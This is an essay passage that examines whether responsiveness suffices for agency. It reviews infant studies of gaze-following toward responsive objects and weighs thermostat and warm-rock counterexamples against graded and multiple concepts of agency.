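However, responding isn't always enough. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) had infants of 12 to 13 months watch a faceless object respond to an experimenter rather than to them. In two experiments with 25 infants in each group, infants followed the object's turn after it had beeped in reply to friendly conversation, but not after it had made the same beeps beside a silent person. When the experimenter clapped two sticks together with a neutral expression, the object replied with the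 same timing as in the conversation, yet infants didn't follow its turn. Nor did they in a further experiment, in which the experimenter watched the object closely while clapping. Infants may be less selective when they interact with an object directly, so this doesn't contradict the 1998 result, but it shows that an observed dependence between two things needn't make either look like an agent.

Adults showed a similar pattern. When asked why a green object had turned, 11 of the 19 who had seen it take part in a conversation used words such as "looking" or "wanting", compared with 2 of the 17 who had seen it respond to stick-clapping. Presumably they all knew it was a mechanical object the researchers had built.

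Stronger dependence doesn't look more like agency either. Tauzin and Gergely (2021), in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, showed infants animations of two shapes taking turns to make three sounds. For one group of infants, each shape repeated the other's sounds exactly. For a second, about half the sounds matched, and for a third, none did. Each group had 48 infants, though the data for the first two came from an earlier study. When one of the shapes later turned towards an object, only the infants in the second group looked at that object more than at another. A shape that copies its partner exactly carries as much information about the partner's signal as possible, but infants responded to it no more than to a shape whose sounds were unpredictable.

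Infants may follow a gaze without attributing agency to the one looking. *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* reports that six-month-olds also follow a person's gaze after attention-grabbing movements such as shivering. According to *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a review of research on gaze and language learning, twelve-month-olds in one experiment followed both a human's gaze and a robot's, but expected to find an object there only when the human had looked. *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants* (2020) found that an actor's gaze affected infants' attention to a target more when the actor was a human than a robot.

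Even if infants do take the furry object to be an agent, that is evidence only of what they believe. In the 1998 experiment, hidden experimenters turned the object by hand and controlled its beeps and flashes remotely, so any agent at work was an experimenter. Responsiveness is a useful cue for infants because, in most homes, the things that answer a sound or a wave are people and pets. But a reliable cue to agency can occur without an agent. The infants also followed an unresponsive object if it had a face, and nobody thinks that having a face makes something an agent.

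### How much the intuition is worth

These experiments help explain why the information criterion seems attractive, but they also cast some doubt on the intuition that a thermostat isn't an agent. A thermostat has no face, holds no conversations and may take several minutes to do anything noticeable, so it lacks most of the cues that lead people to see something as an agent. If a manufacturer gave it eyes and made it chirp when someone complained of the cold, people might well say that it wanted to keep them warm, even though it would control the heater exactly as before.

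People's judgements of agency also vary with things that seem irrelevant. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* (2014) notes that adults attribute agency more readily to the causes of bad outcomes than of good ones. But a thermostat that let the pipes freeze would be no more an agent than one that kept them warm.

Kagan and colleagues cite no survey to support their claim that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. The claim is plausible, but a survey that confirmed it would mainly measure how people use the word. Considered judgements would be better evidence. Many people who understand exactly how a thermostat works still deny that it acts, and not just because it lacks a face. But some of them may deny it because they can predict the thermostat mechanically, and Dennett's Martians could predict us the same way.

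The intuition is therefore some evidence for the premise, but not enough to persuade someone whose theory implies that thermostats are agents. McGregor and colleagues observe that researchers have long disagreed about this. Some classify thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others say they only behave as if they were. The warm rock is the safer counterexample, since few theories of agency imply that rocks are agents.

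Frame-dependence doesn't rescue the criterion either. The criterion is that every responsive system is an agent, and it doesn't specify a frame. If this means that responsive systems are agents in every reasonable frame, then a single reasonable frame that excludes the thermostat refutes it. If it means only that they are agents in the loosest frame, where any influence of input on output counts, then it is true because of how that frame defines an agent, and we learn nothing further about thermostats from it.

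### What each response costs

The simplest response is to reject the criterion. This requires only one counterexample and no theory of agency, so it is easy for anyone who uses the rock as the counterexample. Those who use the thermostat have to say what it lacks, and then either count more elaborate thermostats that have it as agents or add further conditions. Each further condition risks excluding something that does seem to act, such as a newly hatched cuckoo or a person who can't form new memories.

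Another response is to accept the thermostat as an agent. If someone accepts it because it has a goal, they avoid the counterexample, but only by adding a goal to the information criterion. If they accept it only because it responds, they must also accept thermometers, stomachs and warm rocks. This is consistent, but "agent" would then apply to nearly everything that anything else affects. We would need a new word for what people and dogs have in common and rocks lack, and we would have to ask the original question about that word.

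We could instead treat agency as a matter of degree. *Extended Creativity* (2025), a paper on creative work with AI, quotes the sociologist Werner Rammert's argument that a gradual model lets us avoid both reserving agency for humans and flattening the concept. Such a model also suits thermostats, which range from simple to sophisticated with no obvious boundary. But we would then need a scale, and the available ones give strange rankings. By mutual information, a camera would rank far above a bacterium. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose adds up evidence over decisions, so a thermostat that made the right choice every minute for a day could score 1,440 bits, while a juror casting a single vote could score at most 1 bit. If we divided by the number of decisions, the two could tie. A scale also doesn't settle whether the thermostat has a little agency or none, because it might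 score zero on whatever we decide to measure.

The remaining option is to keep several concepts of agency and say which one we mean. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) sorts agency into levels and notes that discussions of morality and free will usually assume the fourth. *Extended Creativity* distinguishes causal agency, the capacity to produce effects, from contingent agency, the ability to respond to context and choose among alternatives. A thermostat has causal agency but only part of contingent agency, because it responds to context without choosing among alternatives. For AI systems, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* defines "functional agency", which includes generating actions towards an objective and adapting them when the system's model of their outcomes changes. A basic thermostat arguably generates such actions but doesn't adapt them in this way.

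McGregor and colleagues, for example, study systems that behave as if they were agents, and leave open whether true agency requires anything more. This lets them include the thermostat without settling its status. But someone who asked whether a thermostat is really an agent may feel that a list of definitions avoids the question. We also risk moving between concepts without noticing. Showing that a system has functional agency, for instance, doesn't show that we can blame it for what it does.
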